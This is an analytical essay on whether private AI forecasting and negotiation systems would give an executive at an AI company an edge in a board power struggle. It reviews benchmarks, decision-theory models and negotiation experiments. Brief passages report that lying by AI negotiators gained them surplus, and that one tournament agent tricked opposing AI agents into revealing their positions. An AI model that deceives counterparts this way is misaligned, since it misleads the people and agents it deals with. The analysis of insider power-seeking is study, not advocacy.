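On 20 April 2026, the superforecaster median led the overall ranking with a score of 70.9, and the best AI entry scored 67.9. The gap was wider on market questions, where Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports scores of 80.3 to 75.8 for that month.

In January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI systems were about a year of progress behind superforecasters. They projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the startup Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

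This result came earlier than the central projection, but it is weaker than an equal score. Lightning Rod's post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall in early July, with 69.3. The company's own model ranked fourth. On market questions, however, Cassi's system had just moved ahead, and on 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. It had also complained that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and didn't work in teams, though teamwork usually makes them more accurate. The institute lists the old human baseline as the first caveat to its result, and it planned a new superforecaster round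 for autumn 2026. In November, Scott Alexander treated parity on ordinary questions as settled in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations at the institute.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and people forecast the same future events, so the comparison doesn't depend on an old human baseline. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks by their results on other questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

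| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bots fell further behind the professionals in early 2025 and then almost caught up. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027.

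AI has also won an open competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. With hundreds of entrants, luck plays a part in who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent cups to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI is equal to people.

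Profits from betting are even weaker evidence of accuracy. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but people who lose money rarely make the news. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day test in which six leading models traded real money, and all six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. Profit also depends on the timing and size of bets, so it can overstate or understate a forecaster's accuracy.

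### What the best systems do

Most leading systems use a general-purpose language model and add several steps.

AI forecasting systems search for information. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions and found that search improved every model's forecasts. The gain correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read per question (0.83) and weakly with its accuracy without search (0.24). Eight models are a small sample, but the result suggests that access to information might matter more to an insider than a slightly stronger model.

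Some AI forecasting systems make several forecasts and average them. xAI averaged eight. The squared error of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual squared errors, and the difference equals the variance of the forecasts. If two runs say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging ten runs improved one forecaster's Brier score by 6.6%. But including weak forecasters can cancel the benefit. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten.

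*They adjust to the crowd.* If Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews it and may change it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on past questions with known outcomes to correct another system's contradictory forecasts. Because a system usually answers each question separately, it may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%, which is impossible. The correction improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the measures of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Without such a correction, an executive who asks whether her board will remove her, and separately whether it will keep her, might get two probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

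### Leaked answers and copied prices

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so many researchers test AI on past events and tell it to use only what people knew then. The answers can still leak in through the model's training data, or through search if an old web page has since been updated. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by limiting search dates, having a model screen the search results, cutting off data series at the forecast date and blocking the sites used to settle the questions. A later check flagged 1.5% of the search results that had got through.

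Wang and colleagues posed all their questions as of 1 July 2026 and gave the models two sources, an archive of pages saved before that date and screened live web search. The archive can't contain later news, and it provided about four fifths of the total gain from search, so leaked answers probably explain little of that gain. Most of the models were released after the forecast date, however, so they might have learned the outcomes in training. Wang and colleagues argue that they hadn't, because without search the best model scored only 55, barely above the score for always forecasting 50%.

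Models can also copy market prices, which is a subtler problem. ForecastBench's market questions include a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and according to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would give an index of 70.9. Of the 527 entries he tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

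Murphy also compared AI systems with a non-AI formula that uses the market price on market questions and historical base rates on dataset questions. On questions from autumn 2025, the formula scored 69.9 overall, Cassi's system 70.8 and Murphy's own system 73.3. Only Murphy's system did significantly better than the formula overall, and its gain on market questions was small enough to be due to chance.

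The best systems can do more than copy market prices, at least when the news covers the subject well. When Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, six of their eight models still came within 3 index points of Polymarket's price on 54 questions if they could search. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. An insider forecasting a confidential board vote has no market price to use, but the low scores of baseline models tested without a price may understate what the best systems can do, because those models had fewer tools than the systems in the main ranking.

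### Rare, secret and strategic events

An average score can hide serious errors about rare events. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. Forecasting 1% for a coup whose true chance is 3% adds only 0.0004, while forecasting 70% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.04, a hundred times more. A plotter or a government might care far more about the first error. Murphy's system limits its submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so it can't express smaller risks.

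Secret events are also hard to forecast because search can't find evidence that isn't public. In the cases Wang and colleagues examined where search had corrected a model's mistake, the decisive evidence was already public. On about a quarter of their questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with and without search. In geopolitics, search helped little or made forecasts worse, plausibly because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. Some models also gave more weight to specific but unofficial reports than to newer official statements. An insider could give a system private documents, but these benchmarks don't measure how much that would help.

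Advice often depends on a conditional forecast, such as whether the executive will keep her job if she calls the vote early. Alexander writes that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast might not be good advice. Executives who rush a vote may do so because they are already losing, so a forecast that early votes usually end badly wouldn't show that calling one causes defeat.

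The institute tests causal forecasts using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a company or a country. But performance in a game may not carry over to boardrooms, where people react to rumours and old grudges.

The executive also has to know which questions to ask. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to propose smaller questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about a larger one, such as whether a recession is coming. It scored each proposal by how far the larger question's Polymarket price moved when the smaller one was answered. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used price movements at random moments. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on these results.

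Finally, an insider would find it hard to check how well a private AI system forecasts on her own problems. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions. If she needed a similar number to show that the system beats her own judgement, and asked it about one confidential decision a month, the test would take about 29 years.

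## How much is a slightly better forecast worth in a contest?

A forecast is worth something only if it changes what its user does. Suppose the executive is considering calling a board vote that would give her sole control of the company's AI research. She gains 10 if she wins the vote, loses 10 if she is defeated, and gains nothing if she never calls it. At even odds, her expected gain from calling it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

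Now suppose she has an adviser that can tell votes with a 55% chance of success from votes with a 45% chance, and the two kinds are equally common. If it forecasts 55%, she calls the vote and expects to gain 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1. If it forecasts 45%, she doesn't call the vote and gains nothing. The adviser is therefore worth 0.5 on average. An adviser that can tell 90% chances from 10% chances gives her an expected gain of 8 half the time, so it is worth 4.

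| Forecasts the adviser makes | Brier score | Average value to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.2475 | 0.5 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 3 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 4 |
| 100% or 0% | 0 | 5 |

A forecast's value rises in proportion to its distance from 50%, but the Brier score improves with the square of that distance. The 55% adviser therefore achieves only 1% of the possible improvement in the Brier score but 10% of the possible value. A lead that looks negligible on a forecasting benchmark can be worth having when a decision is finely balanced.

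If the decision isn't finely balanced, the same lead may be worth nothing. Suppose the executive already has a 70% chance of winning, so calling the vote is worth 4 without any advice. An adviser that separates 75% chances from 65% chances doesn't help, because she calls the vote either way. To be useful, it must sometimes forecast less than 50%. If it forecasts 90% three fifths of the time and 40% the rest of the time, she calls the vote only when the forecast is 90%. She then gains 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, so the adviser is worth 0.8.

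This assumes she can choose whether to hold the vote. If her rivals call a vote to remove her, knowing she has a 45% chance of winning helps only if she can act on it, such as by offering a settlement or trying to persuade a particular director.

An average score also can't show which of two forecasters is worth more to her. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) explain in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that this is true only when the worse source is equivalent to the better one with random noise added. If a private system forecasts elections better than a public one but lawsuits worse, neither is at least as good for every decision, and a board facing a lawsuit should prefer the public one.

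### Small edges over many bets

A small edge becomes much more valuable if its holder can use it repeatedly and reinvest the winnings. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a "private wire" that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. The wire is sometimes wrong, so if he always bets everything, he will almost certainly go broke eventually, even though this strategy maximises his average winnings. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he instead stakes a certain fixed fraction of it each time.

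At even odds, with a probability p of winning, the best fraction is f = 2p − 1, and the growth rate per bet is:

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

If p is 55%, he should stake 10% of his money each time, and g is 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005. His money then grows by about 0.5% a bet. Over 250 independent bets, about one for each trading day in a year, that multiplies it by roughly 3.5. He would still have about a 22% chance of ending up with less than he started with. Staking 20% each time would cut his long-run growth to slightly below zero.

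The growth rate would be more than 70 times as high with a 90% chance of winning as with a 55% chance, whereas in the one-off vote the 90% adviser was worth only 8 times as much as the 55% one.

Kelly thought the wire could stand for all of an investor's inside information. His theory requires that the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary his stakes. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and couldn't reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the best bet.

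Political contests usually resemble the dollar-a-week case, or are worse. The executive can't stake just 10% of her job on a vote, and one loss may end the series. If she has to survive five votes in a row at even odds, her chance of surviving all five is 3%. Raising her chance in each vote to 55% would bring that to only 5%, while raising it to 90% would bring it to 59%.

Small edges can matter in politics when many contests count towards one result. If a party had a 55% chance of winning each of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives, and the results were independent, it would win a majority about 98% of the time. Real seats swing together, so the true figure would be lower, for the same reason that shared errors made the seven directors harder to predict. An insider might also use the forecasts in financial markets, where she could bet repeatedly, and spend the profits on politics.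 But unlike Kelly's gambler, who always gets the original odds, she would move prices as her bets grew.

### Private forecasts and public ones

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished discovery, which is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will eventually learn, such as the result of next month's vote.

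His example is an economy in which everyone owns the same amounts of corn. Next year has a 60% chance of being good, in which case each person will receive 200 units. In a bad year, each will receive 80. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit if next year is good costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. His 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but only he knows it, so he sells them for 80 × 0.5 = 40 and buys 40 / 0.3 = 133 more good-year claims. If everyone learns the same thing at once, nobody will buy the bad-year claims. Prices adjust, and people end up with the corn they would have had anyway.

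| Next year | Nobody knows in advance | Everyone knows | One person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 200 | 333 for that person |
| Bad | 80 | 80 | 200 for that person |

In this economy, foreknowledge produces no extra corn, so the informed person's gain comes entirely from the people he trades with. When people can also invest, a public forecast makes the whole community better off, because everyone can invest in producing corn for the kind of year that is coming. A private forecast does not, because its owner can go on producing corn for the wrong kind of year and sell claims to that corn to people who don't know which kind is coming.

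Hirshleifer also noticed that the informed person has a reason to publicise the forecast after trading on it, because prices then move in his favour. An executive who foresaw a regulator's inquiry could sell the exposed business and then leak the news. He could also try to sell the forecast, but buyers would have trouble telling it from a false one.

### When known information hurts its holder

In Hirshleifer's example, nobody knows that the informed person is informed. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game, devised by Bassan and colleagues, that shows why this matters. A card is red or black with equal probability. The first player announces a guess, and then the second player announces hers. If both name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

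When neither player has seen the card, the second player does best by naming the opposite colour to the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2, so the extra information makes both worse off.

Now suppose that only the first player sees the card. If the second player knows this, she copies his guess, and he gets $2 instead of the $3 he would have expected if he hadn't looked. If she doesn't know, she names the opposite colour as usual, and he gets $6.

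She may also only suspect that he has seen the card. Let s be the probability she assigns to this. Copying him earns her $2. Naming the opposite colour earns her nothing if he has seen the card and $3 on average if he hasn't, so she can expect $3(1 − s). She therefore copies him when s is above one third, and he then gets $2 whether or not he has looked. A rumour that an executive has a superhuman adviser could therefore hurt the executive as much as having one that everyone knows about.

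In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study a "maven", someone who holds information that matters to the players of a game but doesn't play it. They examine which outcomes the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell the players, and what that power is worth. Lehrer and Rosenberg, in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (2003), cite them for the finding that players sometimes do better by discarding relevant information. An AI company whose models advise both an executive and her board is in a position similar to the maven's, and might gain more from deciding what each side learns than from entering the contest itself.

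Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. When the first player in the card game looks at the card openly, the second player learns that he has looked, so her knowledge changes too. Neyman instead put both situations into one larger game, so that only one player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same. He proved that this player can't be worse off at equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

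The card game is consistent with this. For any fixed level of suspicion, looking at the card either raises the first player's earnings from $3 to $6 or leaves them at $2, so it never hurts him. He is harmed only by the other player's response, and she can't respond unless she knows or suspects that he looked. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives another game with the same pattern, in which a player's expected payoff is 2 when he is uninformed, 1 when his opponent knows he is informed, and 3 when he is secretly informed.

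Being known to have better information can also spoil a deal. Game Theory 101, a teaching website, explains that ignorance can make a promise to cooperate credible. Two companies unsure how a court will rule on a patent might agree to share it. But if one is known for excellent forecasts, the other may doubt that it will keep the agreement when it expects to win in court, and may fight instead.

Secrecy matters less in a zero-sum contest, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that better information can't hurt a player in such a game, even if the opponent knows the player has it. A vote that one side must win and the other lose is close to zero-sum. But most struggles inside companies and governments leave room for a settlement, so an insider usually gains more by hiding that she has a better adviser than by hiding any single forecast.

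### Using a secret gives it away

Even in a zero-sum game, an informed player can reveal what she knows by acting on it. Suppose one of two research projects will prove valuable, and the executive has learned which one from her AI system. Each month she pushes for one project, and a rival who doesn't know which is valuable blocks one. She gains 1 if she pushes the valuable project and he blocks the other.

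Without the forecast, she would pick the valuable project half the time and escape the block half the time, for an average of 0.25. In the first month, the forecast raises this to 0.5. But if she keeps pushing the same project, the rival will infer that it is the valuable one and block it every month. To hide what she knows, she would have to push both projects equally often, as she would without the forecast. A theorem by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, which Lehrer and Rosenberg build on, gives the long-run value of the game to an informed player. Here it is 0.25, so the average benefit of the forecast falls to zero over many months.

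A single secret therefore loses its value with use. But if a system forecasts the answer to a new question each month, the rival can't learn the next forecast from the earlier ones. He can still learn that her forecasts are good and start copying her, as the second player does in the card game.

### When a small edge decides the outcome

A better adviser can also make the same effort go further, for example by telling the executive which director to lobby. Economists often model such contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If one side makes an effort x and the other an effort y, the first side's chance of winning is:

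P = (ax)ʳ / ((ax)ʳ + yʳ)

Here a is how much more effective the first side's effort is than the second's, and r measures how decisive effort is compared with luck. When r is near zero, the result is close to a coin toss whatever the two sides do. When r is very large, the side with the greater effective effort almost always wins. The table shows the first side's chance of winning when both make the same effort.

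| Decisiveness (r) | 10% more effective (a = 1.1) | Twice as effective (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 87.1% | over 99.9% |

A 10% edge makes little difference when r is 1 but usually decides the contest when r is 20. The edge matters most when the sides are evenly matched. If r is 5 and the rival is otherwise twice as effective as the executive, a 10% improvement raises her chance of winning only from 3.0% to 4.8%. At any value of r, the rival can cancel a 10% edge with 10% more effort.

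Rivals may adjust their effort in other ways too. Suppose that the prize is worth 20, the difference between gaining 10 and losing 10, that r is 1, and that each side chooses its effort to maximise its expected gain after costs. If they are equally effective, each spends 5 and expects a net gain of 5. If the executive is 10% more effective, both spend slightly less, and her expected gain rises to 5.5 while the rival's falls to 4.5, so her edge is worth about 0.5 to her. If she is twice as effective, she expects 8.9 and the rival expects 2.2.

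*The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) finds that telling both sides more in such contests can leave them better or worse off, depending on how the cost of effort curves as effort increases.

Nobody has measured r for a boardroom fight or a struggle within a government. The effective r of a board vote could be low if chance events such as a scandal or an illness sway the directors, even though one extra supporter can settle the vote.

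### Where the calculations break down

These examples assume that the insider can keep her advantage secret. That may be hard for someone at an AI company, since everybody knows what the company makes. Her directors can suspect her of using a private system without catching her. In the card game, a suspected probability of just over one third was enough to remove the benefit.

The examples also assume that people recognise when information will hurt them. Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested this with just over 100 people who bid in pairs for imaginary artworks. Two bidders who know they both value an artwork at $60 should each bid about $60, which leaves the winner with almost no profit. Bidders who know only their own valuation should bid less and keep some profit. Participants earned more when they couldn't see each other's valuations, but about half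 chose to see them when given the choice. Those who disliked unknown odds were more likely to choose this, so some may have wanted the information for its own sake. A real insider might likewise show off an advantage she would do better to hide, and her rivals might fail to notice it.

The most doubtful assumption is that she knows how reliable her adviser is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's analysis covers only people who know how their information arises. Liu shows that people who have only a range of probabilities, and who choose the option with the least bad worst case, may prefer less information even if nobody else would know they had more.

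An adviser that overstates its accuracy can be worse than none. Suppose the executive would now lose 30 instead of 10 if the vote went against her, so she should call it only if her chance of winning is above 75%. Her system forecasts 90% half the time and 10% the other half, but the true chances are 55% and 45%. Whenever it forecasts 90%, she calls the vote and expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. At the true chance of 55%, her expected result is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 30 = −8. She calls the vote half the time, so she loses 4 on average. Without the adviser, she would never have called it. One vote is unlikely to reveal the problem, because she would win it 55% of the time and might then trust the system more.

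## Do AI agents get better terms than people in negotiations?

The executive might avoid a vote by making a deal, perhaps with an investor whose backing would settle the matter for her directors. A private AI system could bargain for her or advise her while she bargains. Being more persuasive than the other side, as AI was in the typed debates, doesn't guarantee good terms, because an investor with a better offer elsewhere can still decline.

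### The surplus and how to divide it

Suppose the executive's company wants to sell an investor a stake that comes with a board seat. Another investor has offered $80 million on the same terms, so she won't accept less. The investor she is negotiating with would pay at most $100 million. These limits are the two sides' reservation prices. Each depends on what that side can get if the talks fail, which negotiators call its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off than walking away, and the $20 million between them is the surplus. At $95 million, the company gets $15 million of the surplus, or 75%, and the investor gets $5 million.

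A negotiator can claim value by taking a larger share of the surplus, or create value by making the surplus larger. Suppose the company would give up $12 million to keep the investor off its board, while the seat is worth only $4 million to him. Without the seat, the company would accept as little as $68 million and the investor would pay at most $96 million, so the surplus grows to $28 million. At a price of $89 million, the company gains $21 million and the investor gains $7 million, so both do better than before even though the price is lower.

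### AI against people

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school bargained with GPT-5 by typed message. Each side knew only its own limits, and they had up to six rounds to agree.

In one exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus across the 68 negotiations in the main analysis. That share of the executive's $20 million would be $2.1 million more than an even split. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead might have come from that role rather than skill.

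The other exercise was a job offer with several terms to settle. Across 40 negotiations, students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. The students had just been taught how to trade concessions across issues. Either the lesson helped them or GPT-5's advantage is smaller when there is more than price to negotiate, and the experiment can't show which.

The researchers also measured how much value negotiators created when paired with their own kind. Pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible surplus in a similar job negotiation, compared with 96% for two copies of GPT-5 and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Software that tracked the other side's priorities and planned each round helped the weaker models most. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students.

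The students are a better comparison than survey volunteers, since earlier research cited by Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that students at this level do about as well as professional negotiators. But they had little at stake and would never meet GPT-5 again. Lying helped slightly in the same project's negotiations between AI models, where a model whose lie rate was one standard deviation higher than its opponent's took about 1.9 points more of the surplus. Unlike the students, an investor who catches the executive's system in a lie can retaliate in the next funding round.

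### How language models bargain

AI agents can match people's results while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which three players hold coloured chips and take turns proposing swaps. Each colour except green has a different, private value to each player. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates 70 cents of surplus.

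The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, with two language models from 2024, and with Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns probabilities to what the chips might be worth to the other players. Whenever someone accepts or refuses a swap, it discards the values that don't fit that decision, then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they still captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible surplus. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, and accepted most of the offers they received. Accepting early often left them without the chips they needed for a better swap later.

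Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so these figures measure how much value similar players created together, not how much a Bayesian agent would have taken from a language model. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit the models' generosity. GPT-5's result against the business students suggests that newer models are less generous, at least when haggling over price.

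*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program calculates every offer and the language model only writes the messages. With this design, a rival with a weaker language model could make up for it with a good pricing program.

### Stronger agents against weaker ones

If both sides send AI agents, the insider's advantage comes from the difference between the agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate simulated sales of real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer knew the list price and its own budget, while the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, was the strong model.

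| Pairing | Price compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|
| Weak buyer, strong seller | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong buyer, weak seller | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

Weak sellers received about 9.5% less on average. These figures cover the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so home prices probably influence the figures most. In a separate test with six sizes of the same model, larger versions got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

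Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared stronger and weaker AI negotiators in trades of real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then haggled for them in an online marketplace without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

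For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

People represented by Haiku mostly didn't notice that they got worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

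Anthropic ran this small pilot on its own staff and compared its own models. A difference of two or three dollars on second-hand goods is also easy to miss. An investor who overpaid by millions might have bankers and lawyers to point it out, but they too would need to know what a fair price was.

### Does the advantage lie in the model or its instructions?

Exclusive access to a better model is worth less if good instructions matter more than a good model, because a rival can write good instructions for a public model. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, but Anthropic didn't assign the bargaining styles at random.

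Instructions mattered much more in an MIT-led tournament reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In the tournament, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the agents played each other in about 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which were friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, reached agreement more often, and this earned them more overall in negotiations with several issues. When they reached a deal, however, they claimed less of its value than colder agents did. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made but created less value.

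In a tournament between AI agents, the agent with the best combined score prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and reached a deal 81% of the time. The agent that claimed the most value tricked opposing agents into revealing their bargaining positions, which relied on a weakness of AI systems that people don't share. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the tournament.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated procurement talks and separated what delay really cost a company from how patient its agent was told to be. The instructed patience had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation their analysis could explain. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, but mid-range and top models did so in at most 0.6%. A better model therefore helps a great deal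 against a very weak one, but a rival with a decent public model already avoids nearly all loss-making contracts.

AI agents' ability to handle many negotiations may be a more reliable advantage than their skill. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated negotiator in 2022 for supplier contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated one by one. This advantage does not help an executive who needs to win over a single investor.

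### AI coaching a person

An executive is more likely to take advice from an AI than to let it negotiate for her. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested both options with 243 people in the coloured-chip game. Each participant played one game with an adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and one with a delegate that made the moves itself. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore them.

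| Type of help | Change in the group's share of the possible surplus (points) |
|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 |
| Coach | +2.6 |
| Delegate | +8.4 |

The comparison groups, from an earlier experiment without AI, captured 53.7% of the possible surplus. Only the delegate produced a statistically significant gain over them, and that gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Even so, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and 19% preferred the delegate.

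The advice was good, but people often changed or ignored it. When players had the adviser, accepted trades that began as AI proposals created about a fifth more surplus than trades players devised themselves. The players had only 60 seconds a turn, and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond. Nobody had told the players that the AI played better than people. An executive with a week to consider a counteroffer could probably make better use of advice, though the elite debaters had hours with AI and improved little.

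Everyone in a game had the same kind of help, so the experiment didn't test private access. When some players used the delegate, even the trades that others proposed without AI created more surplus. So when trades can create value, a better adviser for one side can also help the other.

### The penalty for being seen as AI

Sending an AI delegate is itself a disadvantage if the other side knows about it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can make a deal without the third. People made every decision, but some players appeared to their opponents as AI.

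In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than players with the human label (£0.73 versus £0.88). They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for those with the human label. Exclusion from deals accounted for only 29% of the earnings gap. The rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and a gap remained even when all three players agreed.

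The penalty didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds, and it was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.15) as when they described it as independent (£0.16). Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether people expected AI to bargain differently or thought it deserved less.

An executive who openly delegates to a skilled AI agent might therefore lose some of what it gains her, but she avoids the penalty if she passes off AI advice as her own. In the chip game, opponents couldn't see who was using AI. The penalty probably depends on the setting, since the business students presumably knew they were facing AI and still got worse prices. It is also a greater risk for the executive when she negotiates with several directors, who can form a majority without her, than with a single investor.

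### Skill against alternatives, deadlines and money

The price in a simple sale is r + s(b − r), where r is the lowest price the seller will accept, b is the highest price the buyer will pay, and s is the seller's share of the surplus, b − r. Negotiating skill changes s, and a better alternative for the seller raises r. In the executive's sale, the investor's limit, b, stays at $100 million.

| Situation | Lowest price the company would accept | Company's share of the surplus | Price |
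|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $80 million | 50% | $90 million |
| More skilled negotiator | $80 million | 60.3% | $92.1 million |
| Rival investor raises his offer | $90 million | 50% | $95 million |
| Rival investor withdraws | $60 million | 50% | $80 million |
| Rival withdraws, more skilled negotiator | $60 million | 60.3% | $84.1 million |

The more skilled negotiator here does as well as GPT-5 did against the students, but that isn't enough to make up for losing the rival investor. Doing so would require a 75% share. Finding another bidder is worth more to the company than having a superb negotiator, although a private system might also help find one.

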